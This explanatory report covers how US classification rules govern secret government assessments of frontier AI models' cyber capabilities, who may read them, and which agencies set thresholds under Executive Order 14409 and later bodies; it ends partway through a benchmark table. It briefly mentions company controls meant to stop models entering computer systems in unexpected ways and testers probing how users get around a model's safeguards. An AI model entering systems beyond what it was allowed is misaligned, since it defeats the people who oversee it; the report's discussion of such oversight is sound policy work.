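# Security clearance and the division of expertise in government decisions on frontier AI

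## What is a classified assessment of an AI model, and who may read one?

A classified assessment of an AI model is a government evaluation in which officials have formally marked some or all of the test tasks, pass mark or results as secret. The models are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Governments test them to learn whether they could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, and some of what the testers write down would be useful to people trying to do those things.

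The subject became pressing in the United States in 2026, when frontier models proved able to find flaws in important software that people had overlooked for years. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the developer Anthropic announced in April that it would give its model Mythos to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before anyone else had it. In June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which requires a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not define that phrase, and nobody has a right to enforce the order. Whether someone may read an assessment therefore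 depends largely on the much older general American rules for secret information.

### How information becomes classified

Congress has legislated on parts of the classification system, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order. These orders typically set out who may classify information, what levels of secrecy exist, who may have access and how information is declassified, according to *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. President Barack Obama signed the order that governs classification today, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. In the spring of 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, still cited that order when describing its work.

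Four conditions must hold before information becomes classified. First, an official with "original classification authority" must decide to classify it. The President, the Vice President, and the agency heads and officials whom the President designates have this authority, as do subordinates to whom they have delegated it in writing. Second, the government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. Third, the information must fall within one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems. Fourth, the official must judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who significantly doubts that information needs to be classified is supposed to leave it unclassified.

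The condition about ownership matters more for AI than for most subjects, because private companies build the models. If a developer tests its own model with its own tasks, the results belong to the developer, and officials cannot classify them merely because they are alarming. If an agency runs the test, or the developer runs it on an agency's behalf, the order can cover the results. Under the order, a contractor or grantee who comes across information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

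The classification level depends on how much harm the official expects from disclosure. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official who is unsure between two levels must choose the lower.

Very little classification, however, involves a fresh judgement of this kind. Anyone who quotes, paraphrases or summarises classified material must carry its markings over into the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it requires no original classification authority. In fiscal year 2016, the oversight office counted 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one (figures reproduced in Price, 2017, *National Archives*). The figures are a decade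 old, but the mechanism has not changed. If an authorised official decides that the pass mark of a cyber test is Secret and records this in a classification guide, which tells staff what to mark, every analyst who later mentions the pass mark must treat it as Secret, though none of them has weighed the harm. A few early decisions can therefore determine for years what outsiders can read about model testing.

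The official must also set a date or event at which secrecy ends. If the official cannot identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25. Under the default, an assessment classified in 2026 would be declassified in 2036, when the model will be mainly of historical interest. A leak before that date does not declassify the assessment.

Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The ban on restraining competition is somewhat relevant to AI, since a government finding about one company's model can be quite valuable to its rivals.

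### Why an AI test might be secret at all

Several of the eight categories readily fit model testing. The order covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", and a good cyber test is likely to contain vulnerabilities. If an agency builds a task around a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, publishing the task reveals the flaw. The category for intelligence methods and cryptology (the making and breaking of codes) applies where testers model their tasks on how the government's own operators break into foreign networks, because a reader could work out the technique from the task.

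Weapons of mass destruction have their own category. A test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon needs questions about the steps that a would-be maker finds hardest, and an answer key that contains the missing knowledge. A reader could learn from the questions alone which steps government experts consider hardest. Another category covers information that a foreign government has supplied in confidence, such as a British test result shared with Washington. The order presumes that disclosing such information would cause damage.

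Congress created a separate classification regime for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and Executive Order 13526 does not change it. The Act's main category, Restricted Data, covers information about the design of nuclear weapons as soon as someone produces it, even if no official has classified it. An agency that tested a model on both network intrusion and warhead design would have to handle the two sets of results under different bodies of law.

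People disagree about whether these dangers justify keeping outside specialists away from an assessment, but the dangers are clearly greater for some pages than for others.

### Who may read the classified parts

Under the White House order of 2009, a person may see classified information only if an agency head or a delegate has found them eligible, they have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the particular information.

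The finding of eligibility is commonly called a security clearance. It follows a background investigation and covers material up to a stated level, so someone cleared for Secret may not read Top Secret material. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017) explains that Congress directed the President to ensure that, in general, nobody gains access to classified information without such an investigation. Congress also required some due process, such as notice to people whom an agency turns down, except where this could damage national security.

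The nondisclosure agreement prohibits readers from revealing protected details, which is a particular drawback for researchers. A researcher who has read an assessment and thinks it is mistaken may argue the point with other authorised readers, but may not publish the argument if it would reveal those details.

Outsiders most often overlook the need-to-know condition. The order defines need-to-know as a determination, made within the executive branch, that a person requires access to specific information "in order to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines is therefore not entitled to read a cyber test of an AI model. Neither is a professor who has spent a career measuring AI systems, unless an agency wants the professor's help with one of its own tasks. Agencies must also establish that a person needs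 access before they begin the clearance procedure, so independent experts cannot get cleared before an agency needs them. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know for historians, former presidents and vice presidents, and some of their former senior appointees, but it has no corresponding waiver for scientific review.

Under the order, a few cabinet-level officials may set up a special access program for exceptionally sensitive matters. Such a program has a short list of readers and stricter requirements than the classification level alone would impose.

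Physical restrictions also apply. Nobody may take classified material off official premises without authorisation, and the computers and networks that hold it must keep unauthorised people out. In practice, the reader usually works in an approved room on an approved network. A specialist who doubts the result of an AI evaluation will usually want to take the logs away, rerun the analysis with familiar tools and ask a colleague, and the rules make each of these harder.

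Some people get access to classified information in other ways. The President holds no clearance because the Constitution gives the office the authority to see any secret, an interviewee told CBS News (2022). Access in Congress is based on the chambers' own rules, custom, and informal agreements with the executive branch. These arrangements include a secrecy oath for all House members and employees, and clearances for congressional staff, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

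The company that built the model has no such route. Its employees must meet the same three conditions as anyone else to read the classified part of an assessment of their own product. If no suitable employee is cleared, the agency can give the company only an unclassified summary that leaves out the protected details. The company could then learn that its model had exceeded a threshold without learning what the threshold was.

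### The parts of an assessment

An assessment can contain both classified and unclassified portions. The agency that writes a classified document must mark which portions are classified, and at what level. If only a small part is classified, the agency must, whenever practicable, move that part into a classified addendum or prepare a version that can circulate at a lower classification level or openly.

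A hypothetical example shows the parts of an assessment that can be separated. An agency wants to know whether a model could attack a water utility. Testers build ten copies of a utility's control network and give the model eight hours in each to seize control of the pumps without human help. Six of the tasks use flaws listed in public databases, and the other four use flaws that the agency discovered and the manufacturers have not repaired. The agency decides in advance that a model that succeeds in six or more tasks is dangerous enough to need special handling, and this model succeeds in seven.

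| Part | In the invented test | Use to an honest outsider | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Ten simulated networks, four with unrepaired flaws | Judging whether the tasks resemble real attacks | Four ways into real utilities |
| Threshold | Six successes out of ten | Arguing that the line is too high or too low | A hint of what the agency regards as dangerous |
| Raw results | Seven successes, with a log of every command | Checking the scoring and the statistics | Working attacks, ready to copy |
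| Conclusion | The model has crossed the threshold | Knowing the outcome | Knowing which model to try |
| Policy advice | Give utilities the model 30 days before its wider release | Disputing the remedy | Very little |

The agency could publish the six tasks with known flaws and withhold the other four. It could publish the score and withhold the logs. The conclusion and the advice reveal no flaw or technique, so an official who wanted to classify them would have to describe some other damage, such as the announcement pointing attackers to a useful tool.

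What the outsider loses depends on which parts of the assessment are missing. Suppose the model has a one-half chance of success on each of the ten tasks, independently of the others. It would succeed on six or more in 386 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure, or about 38 per cent of the time, so a model of middling ability would fairly often cross the threshold by luck. An outsider who learns only that a model crossed the threshold cannot distinguish this model from one that succeeds every time. The outsider would need the score, and preferably several runs, to tell them apart, and would need to see the tasks to know whether either result matters for real water utilities.

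The published parts of an assessment can also reveal the parts that are withheld. Suppose the agency keeps the threshold for special handling secret but publishes scores and conclusions. If a model that scores five escapes special handling and one that scores seven does not, any reader can tell that the threshold is six or seven. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something further that meets the standard for classification. An agency can therefore release part of an assessment, but it has to consider what it has already published as well as the page under review.

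One real case of partial release concerned discoveries made with AI models rather than a test score. On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on what frontier models mean for encryption. It uses the term "super intelligence", which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces to a recent executive order on how agencies are to refer to AI. The three agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, and concluded that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They advised upgrading digital infrastructure quickly but did not name the discoveries or the cryptography.

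In a separate statement the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, taken together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a cryptographer who had only these statements could not tell how worried to be. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details.

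### Secret, confidential, internal or merely unpublished

The joint statement leaves open whether the missing details are classified. They may be, or the companies, which made the discoveries, may be withholding them until others have repaired the affected systems. An outsider can't see the details in either case, but the way to obtain them depends on why they are missing, so it helps to distinguish four reasons why a document about an AI model may be unavailable.

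Classification is the reason described so far that someone may be unable to read an assessment. A reader can gain access by meeting the three conditions for access or by waiting until an official declassifies the material.

Commercial confidentiality protects the developer. A company that gives the government an unreleased model also gives it trade secrets, perhaps including how the model works and how its safeguards might fail. The White House order of June 2026 therefore makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. A security clearance does not lift these restrictions for a reader, but the company's consent may largely do so, because the trade secrets belong to the company.

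Officials also withhold internal deliberation, meaning the drafts and memoranda that staff write before a decision, reasoning that people advise more frankly when they do not expect their advice to be made public. In the invented test, this would include a memorandum from an analyst who wanted the threshold set at seven. The argument for withholding it is strongest while the threshold is still undecided.

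The remaining possibility is that nobody with the power to publish has done so, perhaps for a good reason. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency for measurement standards, began a programme that grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). ExecutiveGov called the data "sequestered". Testers commonly hide their questions because a model trained on the answers will score well without having the ability being tested. They can do this without classifying the questions.

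These reasons overlap. The log of a single test run might contain both an unrepaired flaw, which is classified, and a detail of the model's design, which belongs to the company. Unclassified information is not necessarily public, either. Secrecy News' *Protection of Unclassified Security-Related Information (CRS)* pointed out that Congress has passed a number of statutes that restrict such information on security grounds.

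Executive Order 14409, for example, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their models before release. On 3 August 2026, an official confirmed that the framework was finished. Its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not, but the White House would not publish it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The administration also had not disclosed when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

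It was unclear who had read the White House's AI framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while people familiar with the plans said that those firms and Meta had yet to see the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Both accounts can be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor also noted that a company the White House had not briefed might have to decide whether to join a scheme without being able to read its terms.

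The framework was not classified, according to Constantin. It may have contained commercial information, but its purpose was to set terms for any developer that chose to take part, and such terms are not normally one company's secret. Deliberation was over, at least on the text, once the White House had declared it final. Of the four reasons, that leaves only the administration's choice not to release the document, which it did not explain. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described it as "confidential". The word must have its everyday meaning there, not the lowest level of classification. By then the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to the White House to ask for the framework's release.

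Neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or acknowledge that one had taken place. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had submitted its new model Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

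## Which US agencies hold the classified assessments and decide what follows from them?

OpenAI submitted Astra for review under Executive Order 14409, which gives the most important decision to the NSA. Before the summer of 2026, developers dealt mainly with a civilian office in the Commerce Department, and that office still had its own agreements to test models. Other bodies have since joined the work, so anyone who wants the government's findings must first work out which body to ask.

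### The division of work before June 2026

The Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and CAISSI in autumn 2026. A national security memorandum that President Joe Biden signed in October 2024 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*) divided the testing by subject. The institute was to be developers' main contact in government and, with their consent, to test models before and after release. The NSA was to develop classified tests of whether a model could assist a cyberattack, and the Energy Department tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. Energy was the natural choice because it maintains the country's nuclear weapons and its staff already handle Restricted Data.

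The following month the institute convened the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with specialists from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. A developer could give its model to one civilian agency, which could bring in colleagues with expertise in warheads or network intrusion and the clearances to discuss them.

The civilian office, CAISI, was still expanding its role in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified environments, and that evaluators from other agencies can join in through TRAINS. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release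 access to AI models*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try.

The provision for classified environments lets testers ask secret questions without revealing them to the developer. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it could in principle read every test question, so testers with secret questions need a copy of the model on a network that the government controls or has approved.

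Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the large companies (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI published some reports anyway but later stopped.

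### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The White House order of 2 June 2026 deals with frontier models in its third section, which has an opening sentence and three lettered clauses.

The opening sentence assigns the work to three officials, who had 60 days to do it. They are the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of Defense (whom the order calls the Secretary of War), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's assistant for science and technology; and the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so it can have at most an advisory role by this route, and the order does not name it. The section does not name the Energy Department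 or the Director of National Intelligence either, although the three officials may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

Mythos had alarmed the banks, which helps explain the choice of the Treasury. Another section of the order also makes the Treasury responsible for a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure are to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury and its partners could therefore hold information about many unrepaired flaws, as well as their share of the test material. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating such information in federal systems could make those systems a target.

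Clause (a) instructs the three officials to develop the classified benchmarking process and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Defense Department. This second list does not include the Treasury or Commerce. The Treasury therefore helps to build the test but has no stated part in deciding which score is dangerous. NIST, the Commerce agency that specializes in measurement, has no stated part in that decision either.

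An official who must consult someone has to ask for their view but does not have to follow it. If the director of CISA wanted a threshold of seven successes out of ten and the director of the NSA preferred six, the threshold would be six.

The clause is slightly unclear about what the director determines. It has just mentioned determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and someone else may apply it to each model. On a looser reading, the director also decides whether each model is covered. Clause (b) says only that developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out. The difference matters because scores vary by chance and a model may be very good at one kind of attack and poor at the rest, so someone sometimes has to exercise judgement. The Congressional Research Service's list of the order's tasks, which puts the lead agency first, does not resolve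 this. It lists the NSA as the lead on the benchmark and on access before release, and the Treasury as the lead on a framework through which companies disclose their models.

**Clause (b)** calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners.

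The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the public release may come much later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would be within the terms of the order. The period applies only to covered models, but officials can hardly establish that a model is covered without testing it first. The order does not specify what access the testers get for this earlier testing or how long they may take.

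A trusted partner gets the model early, generally so that it can fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers use the same model to find them. Anthropic had already chosen such partners for Mythos on its own. On the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had limited the model to a small group that included big technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations. The order gives the government a part in choosing partners, but clause (b) has no procedure for disagreements. Elsewhere, the order asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Nothing in the order entitles partners to read the assessment of the model they receive.

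Clause (c) prevents officials from using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The NSA's determination therefore has no direct legal consequence for the developer, who may release a model the day after the agency finds it far above the threshold. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps in coverage, since major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

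But clause (c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the government has other powers. As an example of a different approach, the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Because of this, a company may feel less free to refuse a nominally voluntary review.

### An invented model on its way to release

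Suppose a company called Larkspur builds a model called Finch, and the government's benchmark is the invented test with ten simulated water utilities and a threshold of six successes.

Finch finishes training on 1 March. Larkspur's staff test it on cyber tasks they wrote themselves, and the results worry them. These scores belong to the company. Nobody at Larkspur knows the government's threshold, and the government doesn't know how capable Finch is.

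Larkspur decides to ask whether Finch is covered. On 10 March, NSA testers load a copy onto a classified network and run the ten tasks. Finch completes seven. The testers and any cleared colleagues in other agencies to whom the NSA grants access know the score and the threshold. Larkspur's engineers know neither, though they built the model and might well be able to explain why it failed the other three tasks.

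The director of the NSA now consults the officials named in clause (a), who will need to see both numbers to give useful advice. On 20 March the director determines that Finch is covered, and the agency informs Larkspur. Officials may share the assessment with the company "as appropriate". If Larkspur employs someone with the right clearance, that person may be allowed to read that Finch completed seven tasks, but not to tell the colleagues who must decide about the release. Otherwise the company learns only that its model is covered.

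The government has access to Finch from 1 to 30 April. Officials might use the time to search their own networks for flaws, or to study how easily a user can get around Finch's safeguards. Meanwhile they agree with Larkspur on 40 trusted partners, mostly electricity and water companies, which receive the model on 1 May. The partners can infer that Finch passed the threshold, since the scheme provides this stage for covered models, but not whether it passed narrowly.

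Larkspur releases Finch to the public on 1 June. Customers, independent researchers and any members of Congress who haven't been briefed don't know the score or the threshold, and may not even know that there was a review.

If Finch had completed only five tasks, it would not have been covered. Larkspur could have released it in March, knowing that it had fallen below a threshold but not by how much. If Larkspur had declined the review, Finch would have had no score on the classified benchmark until someone in government tested the public version. And if officials had concluded on 29 April that Finch was too dangerous to release to anyone, section 3 would not have allowed them to stop the release. They could have tried to persuade Larkspur's executives, but the executives might not have been cleared to hear the reasons.

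A developer that submits several models gradually learns something about the threshold. Suppose Finch scored 80 points on Larkspur's own tests and an earlier model, which was not covered, scored 65. Larkspur can guess that the government's threshold corresponds to a score between the two. A university laboratory that has never submitted a model has no basis for such a guess.

### The August framework and the NSA's interest in the models

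The order does not specify who applies the threshold, what access the first test requires, or who has the final say in disputes over trusted partners. The August framework, still unpublished in September, may settle these questions. Constantin said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but did not mention Microsoft or xAI, which had signed testing agreements with CAISI three months earlier.

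The White House told leading developers in August that the scheme would exclude models with open weights, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone may download and alter, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities and makes no such exception. Under the exclusion, an open-weight model as capable as Finch could reach attackers and defenders on the same day, unless its developer gave defenders a head start on its own.

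At an event in Maryland in late August, NSA deputy director Kosiba said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was discussing the voluntary tests with several companies. He did not name the companies, confirm that any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model, or indicate whether the arrangement was fully running. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, described the agency as taking a key role in the testing programme, so it was at least preparing to use the authority the order had given it.

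ExecutiveGov mentioned three kinds of access: a service that the company hosts, a copy of the model inside a government-controlled environment, and use of the model to test the security of classified networks. The copy in a government environment is the safest of these for a test with secret tasks. It also leaves the logs with the government, while a company that hosts the model may keep its own.

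The NSA also wants to use the models in its own work. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April, he set up a task force across the two organisations to bring commercial models onto their most classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which was based on Politico's reporting. The technical expertise was to come mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center. The agency that judges how dangerous a model is would also be one of its most eager users, a double role that has drawn criticism.

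Even so, the NSA cannot count on access to every model. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June amid a supply-chain dispute.

### Memorandum 11

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. It calls for tests of whether a model is reliable and controllable enough for the soldiers and analysts who will depend on it, whereas tests under the order assess how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. The NSA has a part in both kinds of testing and may well apply both to the same model.

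The memorandum gave the Defense Department (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI "at appropriate classification levels". The President's science assistant and the National Cyber Director were to review the methods before publication, "where appropriate". If officials publish some of the methods, outsiders will be able to criticise them even without seeing any results. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which was due in early September. Nobody without access to the annex can be sure that the published text fully describes which agency does what.

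Memorandum 11 also rescinded the 2024 Biden memorandum, including its division of tests by subject. The published text of Memorandum 11 does not assign the Energy Department or anyone else to test models for nuclear risks. The department is to help plan computing facilities, protect AI companies from theft, and develop ways of using AI in national-security work. It may well have continued testing models for nuclear risks, since it still has the laboratories and the specialists, and the Atomic Energy Act still protects the information. But it no longer has a written instruction to do so, unless the annex contains a new one. The order does not fill the gap, because its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model with mediocre hacking ability that gave excellent guidance on building a weapon would not be a covered frontier model.

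The memorandum instructs defence and intelligence agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying a company's models for its staff but continue to evaluate them.

The most relevant provision for specialists outside government is an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of non-governmental experts, who would help federal agencies as needed. The Office of Personnel Management had 120 days to begin setting it up. Its members would presumably need clearances to work on classified assessments. The memorandum does not specify how officials will choose them or whether they may see test results. Agencies would decide when to call on them, so the reserve would not by itself let an expert examine an assessment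 that an agency preferred to withhold.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the Director of National Intelligence, who had no named role in section 3 of the order, became the administration's coordinator for AI. The director oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and has a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. On 4 October Trump chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

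Clayton's three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services also have seats, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, based on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained. Two people from outside the administration advise the group: Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, on national security, and the investor David Sacks,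 Trump's previous AI coordinator, on technology.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By that count the period ends on 12 February 2027, though N1 noted that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, may extend it or transfer the work to another agency. According to Hindustan Times, the force must report to Trump within that period on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks is to lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and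 reviews*.

None of these accounts of the charter and the first meeting mentions a change to the NSA's authority over the threshold. The force may acquire a different kind of information, because Michael leads a committee that is to develop ways for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Such reports would describe what models have done in use or in the developers' own tests, while the classified benchmark measures what they can do when government testers prompt them. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but according to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report such incidents.

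The force has also committed to consulting people outside government and industry. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported Trump's promise that it would reach out to consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, as well as infrastructure providers and AI companies. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House's account of the first meeting named consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates among those the force "will engage with". Neither list specifically includes academic researchers or independent testers of AI models. Consultation also does not give anyone access to classified material, so a civil liberties group will normally have to comment on secret thresholds without having seen them.

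The companies met formally with the force's members on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. They and the officials repeated the government's reassurance about the recent discoveries in cryptography, but most of the meeting seems to have concerned a different way of checking AI models, in which the companies hire the examiners.

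### Auditors whom the companies hire

At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, set up teams to do this, work with independent external auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

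CNA reported that the December meeting set dates for these promises. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

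An auditor under the Accord is in almost the opposite position to a tester at the NSA. The company can show the auditor its own records, which the government generally cannot classify, so the auditor needs no security clearance to read them. The company may also publish the findings. But the auditor has no right to see the classified benchmark, and so may not know whether the model is above the government's threshold. The auditor also depends on the company for the fee, a familiar problem in financial auditing that the board committee may reduce but does not remove.

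The two checks also cover different dangers. The controls the companies are to announce in December concern models that do things nobody asked them to do, while the classified benchmark concerns what a model could do at a user's request. Larkspur's auditor might correctly find that Finch never leaves the systems it is supposed to work on, and the NSA might also be correct in finding that Finch can seize a water utility's pumps on request. The auditor could make its finding public if Larkspur agreed, but the NSA's might remain secret.

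Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI. The Accord gives neither agency a new rule to enforce. But the FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about an audit might count as deception.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026, so far as the published documents and press reports reveal it.

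| Body | What it holds | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The classified benchmark, the threshold and the scores | Where the threshold lies and, on the looser reading of the order, which models are covered |
| Treasury | A share in building the benchmark; reports of software flaws through the clearinghouse | The design of the tests and the framework, jointly with the NSA and CISA |
| CISA | A share in building the benchmark | The same joint design; its director also advises on the threshold |
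| CAISI, within NIST | Results of its own tests under agreements with five developers | How it conducts its own tests; NIST advises on the design of the benchmark |
| National Cyber Director and the President's science assistant | What the NSA shows them in consultation; draft test methods under Memorandum 11 | Nothing alone; they advise on the threshold and review the methods |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons information and the results of any nuclear tests | Nothing under section 3 of the order |
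| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence on foreign AI; a share in writing the standard test methods | The direction of the Super Intelligence Force's work |
| Super Intelligence Force | Companies' incident reports, once the reporting system exists | What to recommend to the President |
| Developer | The model, its own test results and whatever the government shares | Whether to take part and when to release; the choice of trusted partners, jointly with the government |
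| Trusted partner | Early access to the model | How to use it to protect its own systems |
| Auditor under the Accord | The records that the company provides | What to report to the company |

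## Why did the US civilian testing centre stop publishing its reports?

CAISI's reports became scarce in 2026, though they never stopped completely, and no official has explained the decline on the record. According to press reports, White House officials told the centre in June to halt publication. It still released two reports in July, both on Chinese models, and appears to have released no others by late November. CAISI had been publishing less before the halt than press coverage might suggest, which limits how much outsiders lost.

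### What CAISI used to publish

A typical example is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and V4 Pro has open weights, so CAISI needed no permission to test it. CAISI ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It used nine tests in five fields and had committed to them beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

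The table gives six of the nine results, beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | Yes |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% | No |
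| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | Yes |

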